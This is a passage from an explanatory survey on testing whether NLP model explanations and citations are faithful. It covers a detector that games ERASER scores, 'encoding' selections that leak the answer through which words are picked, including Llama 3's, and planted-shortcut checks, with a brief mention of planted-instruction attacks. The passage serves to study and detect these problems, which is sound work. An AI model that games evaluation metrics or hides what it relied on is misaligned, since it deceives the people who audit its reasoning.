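The searches leave the model alone and change the selection. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, left the selection alone and changed how the model responds to edited inputs. They added a *case detector*, a second BERT classifier that recognizes whether a text is an original, a selection on its own or a text with its selection removed. For the two kinds of edited text, it also guesses the original prediction. A simple program then decides what to return:

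- For an original text, it returns the ordinary model's prediction.
- For a selection on its own, it gives the guessed label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its selection, it gives the guessed label a probability of 0.

If the detector makes no mistakes, the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts don't change, but both ERASER scores reach their best possible values, whichever passages the selector picked. In the Halden example, where the model gives "Lund" a probability of 0.90, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.75 to 0.90 and sufficiency would improve from 0.06 to −0.10.

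Hsia and colleagues selected the top 10% of tokens in each text. The table shows some of their scores before and after adding the detector, with ERASER's sign convention for sufficiency.

| Dataset and selection | Comprehensiveness: before / after | Sufficiency: before / after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews, attention | 0.18 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.09 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 / 0.73 | −0.08 / −0.26 |
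| MultiRC, LIME | 0.31 / 0.77 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| MultiRC, attention | 0.28 / 0.68 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| MultiRC, random tokens | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.29 |

With the detector, random tokens on MultiRC scored more than twice as high on comprehensiveness as LIME's selections did without it. Sufficiency improved less and sometimes got worse. The detector also mistook some original texts for edited ones, which lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on MultiRC and FEVER but didn't lower it on the other three datasets. The paper reports identical scores for random tokens on Movie Reviews and BoolQ, and several identical rows for two other datasets, so some of its numbers are probably copying errors, but the main result doesn't depend on them.

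The result matters even for deployed models that nobody suspects of containing such a detector, because a model can respond to signs of editing without anyone intending it. For instance, it might decline to answer whenever a document looks incomplete, which would make almost any selection look comprehensive. Removing unselected passages as a control would reveal this behavior if the model also declined then. The control would not reveal a detector that recognized the absence of the selected evidence in particular, so replacing that evidence with text that reads naturally is a useful second check.

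SelfCite's preference training gives the model little incentive to learn this trick. Both versions of each training response are paired with the full documents and contain the same statements, so training mainly rewards changes in the citations. Directly training the model to lose confidence when evidence is missing would give it much more incentive to learn the trick.

### When the choice of words gives away the answer

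The selector in Yu and colleagues' toy example signaled the label by picking the first or last word of a review. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of this behaviour. Let v be the positions that a selector picks, a the words at those positions, and y the answer. Let E be 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The selection is *encoding* if, for some selections that actually occur,

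p(y | words a at v, E = 1) ≠ p(y | words a at v)

The fact that the selector picked these words then says something about the answer that the words themselves do not.

Their smallest example has three fair coins. If coin 3 lands heads, the label copies coin 1 with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If coin 3 lands tails, the label copies coin 2 in the same way. A selector looks at coin 3 and shows only the coin the label usually copies.

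| What the reader knows | Probability that the label is heads |
|---|---|
| Coin 1 is heads | 0.70 |
| Coin 1 is heads, and the selector picked it | 0.90 |

The first figure is the average of two equally likely cases, 0.90 when the label follows coin 1 and 0.50 when it follows coin 2. The second figure is higher because the choice of coin 1 reveals that coin 3 was heads, even though the selector never shows coin 3.

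Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this selector a perfect score, because the two remaining coins say nothing about the label once the decisive one has gone. EVAL-X, the judge that Jethani and colleagues trained on random subsets, does better. Its score is the average log-probability of the label given only the values shown:

- The selector that hides coin 3 scores −0.44.
- A selector that shows coin 3 as well scores −0.33, the best possible.
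- A selector that always shows coin 3 alone scores −0.69, the same as a blind guess.

An encoding selection therefore can't get EVAL-X's best score, but it can score higher than a selection that doesn't encode. This becomes a problem when a length limit rules out the best selection. In Puli and colleagues' experiments, a method trained to find evidence under such a limit learned to make selections like the one that hides coin 3.

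Hsia and colleagues found another way to pass EVAL-X. They took a classifier's prediction for a film review and selected the review's words most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to meet their threshold. The words do suggest the label, but the procedure would have picked the same ones however the classifier had reached its prediction.

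Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I

Here I is the average mutual information between the answer and whether the selector picks certain words, given those words. It is zero only if the selection does not encode. Estimating it requires a second trained model, which predicts whether the selector would pick the words, with and without knowing the answer. For the selector that hides coin 3, I is 0.102. With the paper's setting of α = 20, the score is −0.44 − 2.03 ≈ −2.48. A selection that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 here, so a lower score indicates encoding, provided the two trained models are accurate.

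With a large enough α, STRIPE-X ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every one that does, so it would rank the useless choice of coin 3 alone above the selector that shows the decisive coin. This makes it better suited to detecting encoding than to ranking evidence by its value.

Puli and colleagues then applied the test to Llama 3. They wrote reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The model had to judge the sentiment and select all the words it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence, which determines which adjective applies to the movie. Its score was −2.78, far below −0.69.

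Such a selection can pass both ERASER tests. In the version that ends by reversing the adjectives, the model selects only "resplendent". The probabilities below are invented for this version.

| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 |
| "Resplendent" only | 0.93 |
| Review without "resplendent" | 0.30 |
| Full review, but ending with "that is it" | 0.04 |

The sufficiency score is 0.02 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.65, both good. Only the last row shows that the answer also depended on a sentence outside the selection. Documents contain similar text, such as a correction notice, a table heading or a statement that one version of a rule replaced another.

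The mutual information is hard to estimate for ordinary documents because the same selection seldom occurs twice. Even though their texts followed fixed sentence patterns, Puli and colleagues used only Llama 3's five most common selections. A tester with a single answer can instead change unselected text that might determine which evidence applies, and check whether the answer changes. For free-text explanations, Nguyen and colleagues report that a model's hidden states contain information about how its explanation will score on their self-consistent sufficiency measure.

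### Checking the tests against a known cause

We should check tests of evidence too, ideally on cases where we know what the model relied on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such cases by inserting new tokens into copies of reviews or comments in the training data and setting the labels by a rule. In the simplest version, one token always means a positive label and another a negative one. In a harder version, the order of two tokens determines the label, and neither token alone predicts it.

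They trained one classifier on the original data and another on data with the planted examples added. Two checks then established that the second classifier used the clue:

1. It should be right almost every time on new texts whose labels follow the rule. BERT and an older LSTM network both managed at least 99.7%.
2. The classifier trained without the clue should do no better than chance on the same texts. Its accuracy was 50%, so the rest of the text did not give away the label.

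An explanation method passes if it ranks the planted tokens at the top. Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of standard methods did poorly even with simple clues. Results could differ significantly depending on details such as whether a method explains a probability or the raw score behind it.

Zhou and Shah used similar clues to check whether methods with good ERASER scores also find the real cause. They randomized the labels, then either planted a sentence that gave away the new label or replaced common words according to it. The table shows the average share of clue words that each method ranked at the top.

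| Method | Sentence planted in both classes | Sentence planted in one class | Words replaced in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Beam search had the best ERASER scores, but it was clearly the best method only when just one class had a planted sentence. When both classes had one, the gradient method beat it, despite having by far the worst ERASER scores of the real methods. Part of the reason may be that removing the planted sentence leaves a familiar input only in the first case. If only positive reviews contain a planted sentence, a review without one looks like an ordinary negative training example. If both classes contain one, the classifier never learned to classify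 reviews without it, so the scores depend on an unfamiliar input, as in Hase and colleagues' example of the mask token.

Finding a planted clue is not enough to validate a method. *Feature salience* (2026) tested explanations of image classifiers with watermarked pictures. Every method gave the watermarked area more importance regardless of the classifier's training, probably because the methods responded to brightness or local contrast. A test with a planted clue therefore needs a second model that receives the clue in its input but doesn't use it. For text, Bastings and colleagues' classifier trained on the original data could be that second model.

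Another way to check the measures is to see whether they rate real explanations above random ones. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures this way and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best while needing the fewest model runs. The same two scores did much worse on this check in the later work on soft perturbation. The check assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, and beating random words is a low standard. The 2022 study suggests using a simple model such as a linear regression in future, because its weights show what it relied on.

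Most of these checks used small classifiers. For large language models, researchers have compared selections with random ones, as Basu and Chakraborty did, and Puli and colleagues have tested for encoding on Llama 3. The nearest equivalent to a trained shortcut is ContextCite's experiment with planted instructions, which used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The experiment used successful attacks, so the experimenters knew the instruction had affected the response, but it tested a method for finding evidence rather than the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

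A tester can adapt the approach to a closed model without training anything, by inventing a fact and placing it in a single passage. Suppose only one of several passages contains an invented catalogue number for the Halden Museum, HM-4172. The model should give that number when the passage is present and not when it is absent. These two conditions correspond to Bastings and colleagues' two checks. A sound removal test should then show a large drop for that passage and almost none for the others, including a decoy with a different but equally conspicuous number. Adding a second copy of the fact shows how the test handles redundant evidence. Making the number depend on a correction notice in another passage shows whether the test can detect a selection that omits the notice.
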